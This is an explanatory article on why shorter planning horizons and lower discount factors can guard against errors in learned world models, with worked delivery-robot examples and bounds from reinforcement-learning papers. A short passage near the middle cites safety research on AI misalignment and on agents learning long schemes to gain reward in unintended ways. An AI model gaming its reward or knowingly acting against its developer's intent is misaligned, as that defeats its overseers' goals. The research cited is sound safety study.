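# Shorter Planning Horizons as Protection Against Errors in a Learned World Model

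## Planning with a learned model: policies, discount factors and horizons

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, planning means predicting what each action would lead to and choosing the one with the best predicted result. To plan, an agent such as a robot or a program needs a description of how the world responds to its actions. Engineers can write that description from physics, or the agent can learn it from data, in which case researchers call it a world model. The planning horizon is how far into the future outcomes count when the agent compares actions.

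A long planning horizon lets an agent account for the late consequences of its actions, and for many years the main reason to shorten it was to save computing time. Another reason is that a learned model's errors can grow as it predicts further ahead, because each prediction rests on the one before it. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) argued that an agent with a model learned from limited data can do better, by its true long-run objective, if it plans as though the future mattered less than it does. Their argument uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how agents learn to act from rewards.

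### States, actions, rewards and value

A delivery robot in an office building can serve as an example. Its state is everything about the present that affects what happens next, which here means its location, its load and its battery charge. Its actions are the things it can do, such as moving along a corridor, handing over an item or returning to the charger. After each action, the robot enters a new state, which depends partly on chance (a door may be open or shut), and receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate result.

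This set-up is called a Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by five items: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the present state and action), the reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the present state and action, earlier history doesn't help predict the next step. Whether this holds depends on how the designer describes the state. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) gives the example of a drone controller that cannot make good decisions about charging because it has no access to the battery level.

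A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, or a probability to each possible action. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards scaled down by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

V(s) = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …), starting from state s.

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. Only the present step counts when γ = 0, but as γ gets close to 1, a distant reward counts almost as much as an immediate one.

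Suppose the robot has time for only one more errand. It can deliver a letter to the nearest office immediately for a reward of 1, or carry a parcel to the far wing for a reward of 3 that arrives ten steps later. With discount factor γ, the letter is worth 1 and the parcel is worth 3γ¹⁰, so the choice depends only on γ.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Steps until a reward counts for half | Value of the parcel | Better errand |
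|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 steps | 3.1 | 0.32 | Letter |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 6.6 | 1.05 | Parcel, barely |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 | 2.71 | Parcel |

In this example the preference flips once, near γ = 0.896, but in other problems it can flip more than once. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a small forked environment in which the best policy takes the left branch for very small and very large γ and the right branch in between. That can happen when one branch gives a small reward immediately and a large one much later, while the other gives a moderate reward after a moderate delay. A somewhat longer horizon therefore does not always bring a planner closer to the right choice.

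For larger problems, planners use the fact that the value of a state equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows. A standard method, value iteration, starts from a guess about every state's value and applies this relation repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, and Chen and colleagues show that the number of passes needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). A shorter horizon therefore takes less computation. At γ = 0.99, the planner needs about ten times as many passes as at γ = 0.9.

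### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

The effective horizon is the sum of the discount weights, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). When γ = 0.9, an agent that earns a reward of 1 on every step forever has a value of 10, the same as if it earned that reward for ten steps without discounting and then nothing. When γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, the example that *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives for this rule of thumb.

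The horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps is only a rule of thumb, because the weights shrink but never reach zero. About 35 per cent of the total weight lies beyond step 10 when γ = 0.9, and about 37 per cent beyond step 100 when γ = 0.99. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the horizon is long enough once everything after it can change the value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by no more than a chosen tolerance. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 5 per cent, that takes 29 steps at γ = 0.9 and 299 steps at γ = 0.99.

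Here, "effective horizon" always means roughly 1/(1 − γ) decision steps. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) instead uses the term for a measure of how hard a problem is to learn. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is ten seconds for a robot that decides ten times a second, and more than three months for a system that decides once a day.

### The goal's discount factor and the planner's

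So far, γ has both defined what counts as a good outcome and set how much weight the planner gives to later rewards. Jiang and colleagues use a separate discount factor for each purpose. The true discount factor is a fixed part of the problem statement and sets the weight on future reward when the policy is finally evaluated. The planning discount factor is a setting of the planning algorithm, which an engineer can lower without changing the agent's objective. Jiang and colleagues call these the evaluation and guidance discount factors, and many later papers keep the names.

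If the delivery company judges its robot at γ = 0.99, the parcel is worth 2.71 to the company. If an engineer sets the planner to γ = 0.8, the robot will deliver the letter, but the company will still judge the result at 0.99 and would have preferred the parcel.

The planner also lacks the true transition probabilities and must estimate them. The simplest method is to calculate, for each action the robot has tried in a given state, the fraction of tries that led to each next state. The resulting table is a world model in the sense used here, a learned description of what each action will lead to. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) notes that AI researchers have no agreed definition of the term, which covers systems from video generators to the simulators inside game-playing agents. The important points for planning are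 that the model predicts the effects of actions and that it may be wrong.

Certainty-equivalence planning finds the policy that is best in the estimated model and acts on it as if the model were exact. Chen and colleagues describe this as typical of model-based methods, which first estimate a model and then optimise with the classical tools. Control engineers use the term in a related sense. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, applies it to a controller that treats its best estimate of a robot's current position and speed as the truth.

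Suppose there is now a fire door on the way to the far wing. The robot has tried the door once and it opened, so the estimated model gives a probability of 1 that it will open. The door actually opens one time in four, and the robot earns nothing if it finds the door shut. A certainty-equivalence planner with γ = 0.99 computes a value of 2.71 for the parcel and sends the robot down the corridor. The true value of that choice is a quarter of 2.71, or 0.68, which is less than the value of 1 for the letter.

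The shortfall, 0.32, is the robot's planning loss at the junction. Planning loss is the value of the best possible policy minus the value of the policy the planner chose, with both run in the real world and scored with the true discount factor. Jiang and colleagues take the largest such gap over all starting states, so a policy has a small planning loss only if it does nearly as well as the best policy from every state. The estimated model and the planning discount factor affect the loss only through the policy they produce. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes two environments with the same states, actions and rewards. The planning environment has the learned transitions and a discount factor no larger than the true one, and the evaluation environment has the real transitions and the true factor.

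The same junction shows that changing the planning discount factor can raise or lower the loss. A planner with a discount factor of 0.8 hands over the letter, and its loss is zero if the door is unreliable. If the door is actually always open, that planner makes the same choice and its loss is 1.71, while a planner with a discount factor of 0.99 has zero loss. A robot that has observed the door only once cannot tell whether the door is unreliable or always open.

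### Three ways to shorten a horizon

Engineers shorten horizons in at least three ways, and a result that holds for one may fail for another.

Lowering the planning discount factor gives later rewards less weight, but they all still count, so a large enough one can outweigh its delay. At γ = 0.8 the robot passes over a parcel worth 3, but a parcel worth 10 would have a discounted value of 1.07 and beat the letter. The planner also still runs its model, however faulty, out to distant steps, but gives those steps less weight.

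A planner can also stop the rollout, the sequence of future steps simulated inside the world model, and add a terminal value that estimates everything that would follow. This shortens the simulation without shortening the horizon of the objective. For example, the planner might simulate five steps, which takes the robot halfway down the corridor, and then add the terminal value for that point. If that estimate is correct, 2.85 at γ = 0.99, the parcel is worth 2.71, the same as in the full calculation. If the estimate is 0.5, the parcel is worth only 0.48 and the robot turns back to the letter. Stopping early limits how far errors can build up from one simulated step to the next, but the plan then depends heavily on the terminal value, which the agent usually has to learn as well.

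Control engineers rely heavily on this method. In model predictive control, a controller solves a short planning problem, carries out the first action, measures the result and solves the problem again. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), careful choices of horizon length, terminal cost (a terminal value with the sign reversed) and constraints can bring such a controller very close to the ideal infinite-horizon controller.

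The crudest method is to stop after a fixed number of steps and ignore everything later. A robot that plans five steps ahead this way gives a parcel it would take longer to reach a value of zero, however much the parcel is worth. Lee gives a simple example of what can go wrong. A system's distance from its target grows by a factor a, greater than 1, at every step unless the controller pushes back. The controller looks one step ahead and adds a penalty for the present distance to a penalty for the effort of pushing, but includes none for the distance that results. Pushing can only increase this total, so the best push is zero. Replanning gives zero at every step, and the system drifts away indefinitely.

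A terminal cost on the distance after the step fixes this if it is heavy enough. With weight r on effort and weight s on that distance, each step multiplies the distance by ar/(r + s), which is less than 1 exactly when s is greater than r(a − 1). For a system that drifts by 10 per cent a step, s must exceed 0.1r.

A hard stop can also be harmless when the task ends within the window, because there are no later rewards to miss. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that tasks with a known end need no discount factor, and that leaving it out avoids a bias towards short-term reward. In some longer tasks, a planner can still act optimally without looking all the way to the end. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice* calls the smallest number of steps it must consider the effective planning window.

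The planning horizon and the discount rate are separate settings, but they interact. *Optimising for the long game* (2025), a study of models for planning energy systems, adapts a 1984 example with two investments. The cost of one rises steadily, and the cost of the other swings above and below that rising line. Without discounting, the cheaper option keeps changing however far the modeller extends the horizon. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year (a discount factor of about 0.97), the choice settles once the horizon reaches about 17 years.

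The commitment period, which is easy to mistake for the horizon, is how long an agent acts on a plan before it observes again and replans. The standard controller in Lee's account may plan dozens of steps ahead but commit to only one.

### Ignorance and safety

Textbooks sometimes justify a preference for early reward on the grounds that a longer delay makes the outcome more uncertain, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) does. This is a reasonable description of the delivery robot's situation, but it does not follow that an unreliable door should make the robot give less weight to everything ten steps away, including the things it can predict perfectly well. The first half of the question here is whether a short horizon is a sound response to ignorance or a crude substitute for knowing which predictions to doubt.

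Another question is whether a short horizon makes an agent safer. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues distinguish mistakes, where an AI system causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, where it knowingly acts against its developer's intent. In their example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. A short horizon might prevent some mistakes because the agent would rely less on unreliable long-range predictions. But it might cause others. If the damage to the line builds up slowly, an agent that looks only a few hours ahead has no reason to avoid it.

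A shorter horizon could also reduce misalignment in some ways and increase it in others. *MONA* (2025) proposes training AI systems on short-term outcomes so that they do not learn long schemes for gaining reward in unintended ways. It describes the optimisation horizon as a dial that trades performance against safety. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) treats a mismatch in horizons as a source of misalignment, because the person the agent works for may care about a longer period than the agent optimises over.

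A myopic agent considers only near-term consequences when it makes a choice, even if it knows about later ones. Myopia is therefore different from ignorance. A robot is myopic if it has a perfect map and knows the door is open, but still hands over the letter because the parcel is ten steps away. A robot that hands over the letter because it doubts the door is open may not have a short horizon.

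## How prediction errors grow as a plan gets longer

A planner observes only the first state of a rollout. The world model predicts the next state from that state and an action, and each prediction becomes the input for the following step. The input to the tenth step is therefore the model's ninth prediction. An error in an early prediction affects all the later ones, which researchers call compounding error.

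Suppose the delivery robot drives down the middle of a corridor, and at every step its model predicts a position 1 cm too far to the left. The second step starts from the wrong position predicted by the first and adds another centimetre. The error after 100 steps depends on the floor. On a flat floor, old errors stay the same size, so the total is 1 m. If the floor slopes down towards the walls, a robot slightly left of centre also rolls further left, so old errors grow as new ones are added. If it slopes down towards the middle, old errors shrink.

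One rule covers all three floors:

next error ≤ L × present error + ε.

Here ε is the largest error the model makes in a single step, and L is the factor by which one step stretches or shrinks the distance between two nearby states.

### Errors that add up

On the flat floor L = 1, and the error after H steps is at most Hε. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves the same bound, capped at 100 per cent, for states that are separate items, such as rooms. Here the error is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong state, and ε is the most it can misplace in one step. If ε is 1 per cent, the error is at most 10 per cent after ten steps, but after 100 steps the bound reaches 100 per cent and no longer rules anything out.

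The error in a policy's value can grow faster than this, because an early error in predicting the next state affects all the later rewards. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the simulation lemma to determine how well an exploring agent must know a state before it can rely on plans that pass through it. The lemma guarantees that a policy's T-step return in the model is close to its true return if every estimated probability and average reward lies within some margin of the truth. The margin is proportional to 1/(N·T·G)², where N is the number of states and G is the largest possible T-step return. With discounted rewards, G can grow in proportion to T, so doubling the horizon can make the margin sixteen times smaller. This accuracy is sufficient, but a planner may need much less.

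Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out the form that researchers now use. Take rewards between 0 and 1, so that no state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ). Let r be the model's largest error about a reward, and m the largest share of probability that it misplaces in one step. E is the largest gap between a policy's value in the model and its true value. In one step, the reward error adds at most r to this gap. The misplaced probability can lead to a worthless state instead of the best possible one, which adds at most γm/(1 − γ). The gap that remains at the next state counts with weight γ. Therefore

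E ≤ r + γm/(1 − γ) + γE, which gives E ≤ r/(1 − γ) + γm/(1 − γ)².

The effect of reward errors thus grows in proportion to the effective horizon, and the effect of transition errors in proportion to its square. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this quadratic growth as the reason some methods simulate fewer than about ten steps.

Lobel and Parr also show that this proof overcounts. It lets the model misplace a fresh share m at every step, even when no correctly placed probability is left. They track what remains instead: after t steps, the true and predicted distributions still overlap by at least (1 − m)^t. The bound then becomes

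E ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − r)/(1 − γ(1 − m)).

The table gives both bounds as a share of the highest possible value, for a model that predicts rewards perfectly but misplaces 1 per cent of probability at each step.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 9% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 99% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 999% | 91% |

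The second bound is the best possible without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches it. In their example, the agent actually stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, but in the model it has a chance m at each step of moving to a state with no reward and no exit. This error lowers the policy's value exactly as extra discounting would. With γ = 0.99 and m = 1 per cent, it has the same effect as lowering the discount factor to about 0.98, which shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

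The planning loss can reach 2E, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one the planner chooses. At γ = 0.99 in the table, a bound of 2E guarantees almost nothing. But as *Predict the Reward, Not the World* points out, the planner will still choose the best option if it beats the second-best by more than 2E.

### Errors that stretch or shrink

Counting misplaced probability treats a prediction that is 1 cm off as no better than one that is 10 m off. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance instead: roughly, how far one would have to move the predicted probability, on average, to match the real one. They then apply the corridor rule step after step and find that the error after n steps is at most

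ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

For L they can use the stretch factor of the real world or of the model, whichever is smaller.

| Stretch factor L | What 100 steps do to one early error | Total after 10 steps | Total after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | It almost vanishes | 6.5ε | 10ε |
| 1 | It stays the same | 10ε | 100ε |
| 1.01 | It grows 2.7 times | 10.5ε | 170ε |
| 1.05 | It grows 131 times | 12.6ε | 2,610ε |

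A ten-step test would hardly distinguish a stretch of 5 per cent from none, yet after 100 steps the total errors differ by a factor of 26. At L = 1.05, halving the one-step error would allow only about 14 more steps for the same total error.

A discount factor γ can offset the stretching in the table if it is small enough. A reward n steps away has weight γⁿ, while an early error can have grown by a factor of Lⁿ, so the weighted error fades with distance only if γL is less than 1. For L = 1.05, γ has to be below about 0.952, which means an effective horizon shorter than about 21 steps.

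These are worst cases, because L is the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between any two states. Asadi and colleagues calculate L = 2 for a grid of squares with obstacles, since two robots on neighbouring squares can end up two squares apart if they make the same move and a wall stops one of them. In theory, errors could then double at every step, although most moves in such a grid don't increase the distance at all.

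When L is below 1, the system settles, and the error never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the rollout. A long horizon therefore reduces accuracy only slightly. For example, a model may predict the path of a marble in a bowl badly and still correctly predict that it ends up at the bottom.

Both formulas treat ε as fixed, but a rollout can lead a model into states unlike any in its training data, where its errors are much larger. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) gave an early demonstration with a simple game in which the player shoots at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves back and forth. The model predicts the next image from the current one alone, so it cannot tell which way a bullseye is moving, though it can predict everything else perfectly. It soon puts a bullseye in the wrong place. The real game never produces such an image,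 so the model's next prediction contains more errors, and within a few steps the targets disappear from the predicted images. The model was useless for planning even though its one-step error was the lowest possible for a model of its design.

Talvitie's remedy was to run the model alongside the real game and train it to predict the game's next image from the faulty image the model had produced. This method is less suitable when the game involves chance. If the real coin lands heads and the simulated one lands tails, the training penalises even a perfect model for predicting that its coin will stay tails.

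### How planners find the errors

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed plan. Choosing the plan with the highest predicted value favours plans whose value the model overestimates, which researchers call model exploitation.

Suppose the robot's building has 40 fire doors, and each opens one time in four. The robot has tried each door once, and ten opened. Its model gives those ten a probability of 1 and the other thirty a probability of 0. Averaged over all the doors, the estimate is exactly right. But the planner will only choose routes through the ten doors whose estimates are too high. If a route passes through three of them, the model gives it a probability of 1, while the real chance of success is 1 in 64.

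*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* treats compounding error as a problem of decision-making as well as prediction, and cites earlier work that called the effect "hallucinating value". It also explains why the simulation lemma requires accuracy in every state. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a second version of the lemma that requires only average accuracy on the data, but adds a term for how far the evaluated policy departs from the one that collected the data. A planner that searches widely can make that term large.

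Lengthening the plan makes exploitation worse because each plan's predicted value contains more error and the planner has more plans to choose from. With four possible actions at each step, there are 256 four-step plans and more than a million ten-step plans.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests show all of these patterns, though seldom as neatly as in the formulas. Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *SmallWorlds*, compared four kinds of world model on tasks that included simulated physics, where the exact answer is available at every step. They trained all four on the same randomly collected episodes without rewards, so the results concern prediction alone. Each model received ten real steps and then predicted the next 90 without further observations.

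One of the four, MoSim, learns to predict how fast the state changes, much as equations of motion do. On a task with a rotating solid body, its mean squared error was about 0.0000001, compared with 0.001 for a diffusion model, 0.02 for a transformer and 0.08 for a recurrent network. But MoSim's error grew exponentially with rollout length. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because MoSim calculates each state only from the previous one and has little ability to correct itself.

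The errors of the other three models grew less, but this does not make them better predictors. Li and colleagues suggest that their errors may grow less because the models gradually use less information about the particular sequence and rely more on general patterns of motion. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell as the rollout went on, probably because the object came to rest and its later states were easy to predict.

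*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies models of networks whose nodes represent agents, tools or skills and whose links show which of them depend on each other. Its error bound has the same form as that of Asadi and colleagues, but L now depends partly on how the nodes connect. The part of L that comes from the network is 2 when 50 nodes form a chain and 49 when every node links to every other. The bound therefore allows errors to grow much faster in the dense network.

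In Song and Cai's simulations, prediction errors mostly shrank or grew slowly as the predictions got longer. When the links stayed fixed, the median error after 32 steps was lower in the dense network (0.00017) than in the chain (0.0005). Five of the six model designs had a smaller median error at eight steps than at one, and the error then rose only moderately up to step 48. Small disturbances that Song and Cai introduced on purpose died away quickly.

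Some failures don't show up in the medians. The sixth design did badly from the start and got worse. In networks where a few hubs hold most of the links, Song and Cai recorded diverging rollouts in all three repetitions. Their bound is a better guide to how fast errors grow than to how large they become, and even the measured growth rates were mostly close to zero.

The planning loss, which Song and Cai call regret, was much larger at 32 steps than at one step for every network shape. They see this as evidence that long rollouts cause the planning failures. Part of the increase would occur even if the errors stayed constant, because a 32-step plan has more reward to lose than a one-step plan. Still, the result agrees with Talvitie's example, which shows that a low prediction error does not guarantee a good plan.

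When the links also changed during a rollout, errors in predicting the links made the node predictions worse, and vice versa. Models trained only on fixed links had errors about 11 times as large after 32 steps as models trained on changing links, and they did worse in all 36 comparisons.

### Remedies

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, call long-range consistency the most significant technical bottleneck for world models. The most common remedy in their survey is to keep rollouts short. One well-known method, MBPO, starts each simulated branch from a real recorded state and increases the branch length from one step to as many as 25 as training proceeds. The more recent DreamerV3 uses 15 steps.

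A different approach is to predict several steps at once, so that the model does not take its own predictions as input. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) proposed an early model of this kind, which takes a whole sequence of actions and predicts the state that follows the last one. Zidan and colleagues report that a later diffusion model, which generates many future steps together, performed 44 per cent better than one-step models on simulated locomotion tasks. They add that such methods still struggle with complex images. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* also analyses models that skip the simulation and predict a plan's final value directly. The bound on their planning loss does not include the number of steps, but it is useful only if the direct prediction is accurate, which may be hard to achieve for a distant outcome.

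Hierarchical models reduce the number of predictions by making each high-level prediction cover several steps. In Director, a high-level "manager" chooses intermediate goals and a low-level "worker" carries out the short movements between them. If each high-level prediction covers ten steps, a 100-step plan needs ten consecutive high-level predictions instead of 100. But the designers have to find sensible places to divide the plan, and Zidan and colleagues warn that a planner can exploit errors at each level.

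*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* also recommends returning to real observations at intervals and using measures such as ensembles of models to reveal where predictions are uncertain. If L = 1.05 and the robot checks its position every ten steps, the accumulated error stays below 12.6ε instead of reaching 2,610ε. This helps while the robot is moving, but it still has to predict the whole route when it chooses between the letter and the parcel.

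An agent can also vary the horizon from place to place. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains an agent to estimate how much model error will accumulate from each state and choose its rollout length accordingly. The delivery robot could then plan far ahead along corridors it has driven thousands of times, but only a few steps ahead near a door it has tried once.

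## Why planning with a lower discount factor can produce better policies

A lower discount factor can improve a planner's choices even when the plan is too short for errors to compound. Suppose an agent can choose action A, which gives an immediate reward of 1, or action B, which gives no immediate reward but has a fixed chance of giving a reward of 5 at the next step. The agent knows the size of each reward but not the probability that B gives one, and it has tried B three times.

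With a true discount factor of 0.99, B is worth 4.95 times the chance that it pays, so it beats A if that chance is above about 20 per cent. If B paid once in three tries, a certainty-equivalence planner estimates the chance as one third. With a factor of 0.99, it values B at 1.65 and picks it. With a factor of 0.5, it values B at 0.83 and picks A, and it would pick B only if B had paid at least twice in the three tries.

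The table gives the results for two versions of B, with the planning loss averaged over everything that could happen in the three tries.

| True chance that B pays | Better action | Planner at 0.99 picks B | Planner at 0.5 picks B | Average loss at 0.99 | Average loss at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A | 27% | 3% | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 40% | B | 78% | 35% | 0.21 | 0.64 |

The lower factor prevents most of the mistakes when B seldom gives a reward but causes many when B often does. An agent that could face either version of B would do better with 0.5 only if the chance of facing the less rewarding version were above about 78 per cent. Planning with a low discount factor amounts to assuming that delayed gains seen in limited data are mostly spurious. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a lower factor gives the same values as a pessimistic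 choice among a set of models.

More data helps only one of the two planners. If B gives a reward 30 per cent of the time, it is the better action, worth 1.49. After enough tries, the planner with a discount factor of 0.99 will almost always pick it. The planner with a discount factor of 0.5 picks B only if the estimated chance of a reward is above 40 per cent, so after enough tries it will almost always pick A, which is worth 0.49 less.

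### How the horizon limits the choice of policies

Jiang and colleagues explained the benefit of a lower discount factor by comparing planning with curve fitting. A very flexible curve can pass through every point in a small data set and still predict new points badly because it has fitted the noise. This is called overfitting, and allowing only simpler curves reduces it. A certainty-equivalence planner can overfit in a similar way when it searches for the policy that scores best in a model built from little data. Lowering the planning discount factor can reduce this overfitting because it leaves fewer policies that the planner could choose.

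To prove this, Jiang and colleagues fix the states, actions and rewards, let the transition probabilities vary freely, and count the policies that are optimal for at least one choice of those probabilities. With a planning discount factor of 0, only one policy can be optimal, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every state (assuming there are no ties). Raising the factor can add policies to this set but never removes any. With S states and A actions there are Aˢ possible policies, and for a factor close enough to 1 the set contains at least Aˢ⁻² of them, unless the highest immediate reward is the same in every state. For 10 states and two actions, that is at least 256 of 1,024 policies.

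The choice between A and B is a small example of this. A planner with a discount factor below 0.2 picks A regardless of the results of the three tries, because even a certain payment of 5 would be worth less than 1 after discounting.

The proof that policies never leave the set as the discount factor increases works by slowing the world down. If a policy is optimal in some world with a factor of 0.5, we can build a second world in which the agent, at each step, stays where it is with a probability of about 99 per cent and otherwise moves as it would in the first. With a factor of 0.99, every policy's value in the second world is exactly 50 times its value in the first with a factor of 0.5, so the same policy is optimal. A suitable probability of staying put exists for any increase in the factor.

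To prove that the set becomes large, Jiang and colleagues start from an almost arbitrary policy and build a world where following it leads permanently to the state with the highest reward, and deviating from it to a state with a lower reward. If the discount factor is high enough, this permanent difference in reward outweighs any immediate reward, so the policy is optimal. The construction fixes the policy's action in only two states, which is why the exponent is S − 2.

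Worlds like this are contrived. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* estimated how many policies can be optimal in problems with 10 states and two actions by drawing random transition probabilities until 5,000 draws in a row produced no new optimal policy. The number of policies grew roughly as 11eᵝ − 10, where β is the planning discount factor, which gives only about 20 policies at 0.99. The growth was gradual, which is useful because a jump from one policy to hundreds would leave no useful setting in between.

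### A bound with two opposing terms

Jiang and colleagues then turned the size of the set into a limit on the planning loss. Let γ be the true discount factor, β the planning factor and R the largest possible reward. The agent knows the rewards, none of which is negative, and estimates the transitions from n samples of every action in every state. With probability at least 1 − δ,

planning loss ≤ R(γ − β)/((1 − γ)(1 − β)) + 2Rq/(1 − β)²,

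where q = √(ln(2SAN/δ)/(2n)) and N is the number of policies that could be optimal at β.

The term R(γ − β)/((1 − γ)(1 − β)) is an upper bound on what the agent could lose by planning over too short a horizon with a perfect model. It equals R times the difference between the true effective horizon and the planning one, so it is zero when β = γ. The term 2Rq/(1 − β)² is an upper bound on what the agent could lose because its model is only an estimate. It grows with the square of the planning horizon and shrinks as the agent collects more data.

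Since no reward is negative, raising the discount factor from β, which the planner uses, to the true factor γ never lowers a policy's value, and raises it by at most the horizon cost. The best policy therefore gains at most the horizon cost, and the planner's policy loses nothing. So the true planning loss is at most the horizon cost plus the loss that the planner's policy would have if β were also the true factor.

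As before, that remaining loss is at most twice the largest error in a policy's value. Only errors about policies that could be optimal at β matter, because the best policy and the chosen one are both in that set. A smaller set leaves fewer chances for a large error.

The value error is at most 1/(1 − β) times the model's one-step error. Jiang and colleagues measure the one-step error as the difference between the average value of the n next states in the data and the true average. Each of these values lies between 0 and R/(1 − β), so a one-step error larger than Rq/(1 − β) is very unlikely by Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to be from the true average. This has to hold for every state, action and policy in the set at once, so the logarithm includes the number of each. One factor of 1/(1 − β) in the model-error term comes from the size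 of the values, and the other comes from the accumulation of one-step errors.

The next table uses R = 1, γ = 0.99 and q = 0.004.

| Planning factor β | Effective horizon | Horizon cost | Model cost | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 99 | 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 90 | 0.8 | 91 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 80 | 3.2 | 83 |
| 0.98 | 50 steps | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| 0.985 | 67 steps | 33 | 36 | 69 |
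| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0 | 80 | 80 |

For a fixed q, the bound is lowest at an effective horizon of 1/(4q), or 62.5 steps here. Because q is proportional to 1/√n, doubling this horizon requires four times as much data.

The bound explains why the loss should first fall and then rise as the planning horizon gets longer, but its values, such as those in the table, are little help in predicting how large the loss will be or which factor is best. In a problem with 10 states and two actions, q falls to 0.004 only after about 425,000 samples of each action in each state, if N is 1,024 and the bound is to hold with 95 per cent confidence. Even then, the bound guarantees only that the agent will lose no more than 69, when the most it could lose is 100. With 1,000 samples per pair, the lowest value of the bound is 98.5. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting* plotted the bound for random problems, and the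 U shape was visible only for a fairly narrow range of sample sizes. Beyond 900,000 samples per pair, the true factor gave the lowest value.

The logarithm also weakens the analogy with overfitting, at least for small problems. Allowing all 1,024 policies instead of one raises q by only 43 per cent, while lengthening the horizon from one step to 100 multiplies 1/(1 − β)² by 10,000. So the bound favours short horizons here mainly because long-horizon values are large and errors in them add up, as in the simulation lemma. The number of policies matters more in larger problems. With 1,000 states and two actions, allowing every policy instead of one raises q almost eightfold.

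Jiang and colleagues proved a second bound for agents that must also estimate the rewards. It replaces the number of policies with Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a family of functions can match random noise. They did not prove that this measure increases with the planning factor, but its average over 10,000 random problems clearly increased. *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon* (2024) reports the same two opposing effects when an agent learns from recordings of an expert.

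### Tests on random problems

For their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and two actions. Each action could lead to five randomly chosen states, with random probabilities, and had a random average reward between 0 and 1. The true discount factor was 0.99. To collect data, an agent started in a random state and took ten random actions, and it did this 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. They drew 1,000 data sets for each problem and each amount of data. On average, the agent tried each of the 20 state-action pairs 2.5 times in the smallest data sets and 25 times in the largest.

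They then built a model from each data set, planned with eleven different factors from 0 to 0.99, and measured the true loss, averaged over starting states. The best planning factor was between about 0.4 and 0.65 on average, an effective horizon of less than three steps in problems whose true horizon was 100. The theoretical bound would have led to a factor of 0 for every data set, so it overstated the danger of looking ahead. The best factor rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost all the individual problems. *POMRL* (2022) reports that accurate prior knowledge of the transitions also raises the best factor.

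In a related test with known rewards, Jiang and colleagues compared each policy's value in the estimated model with its value in the real problem. The value in the model always rose with the discount factor used for planning, but the value in the real problem rose at first and then fell, as happens with overfitting.

Jiang and colleagues also tested RockSample, a benchmark in which a rover decides which rocks to sample without being sure which are valuable. The planner had an exact simulator but too many possible futures to examine them all. It used UCT, a search method that simulates many trajectories from the present state and concentrates on the promising ones. They limited the search depth instead of lowering the discount factor. An intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated trajectories rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.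 Sampling error can therefore make a deep search worse than a shallow one, even with a perfect simulator.

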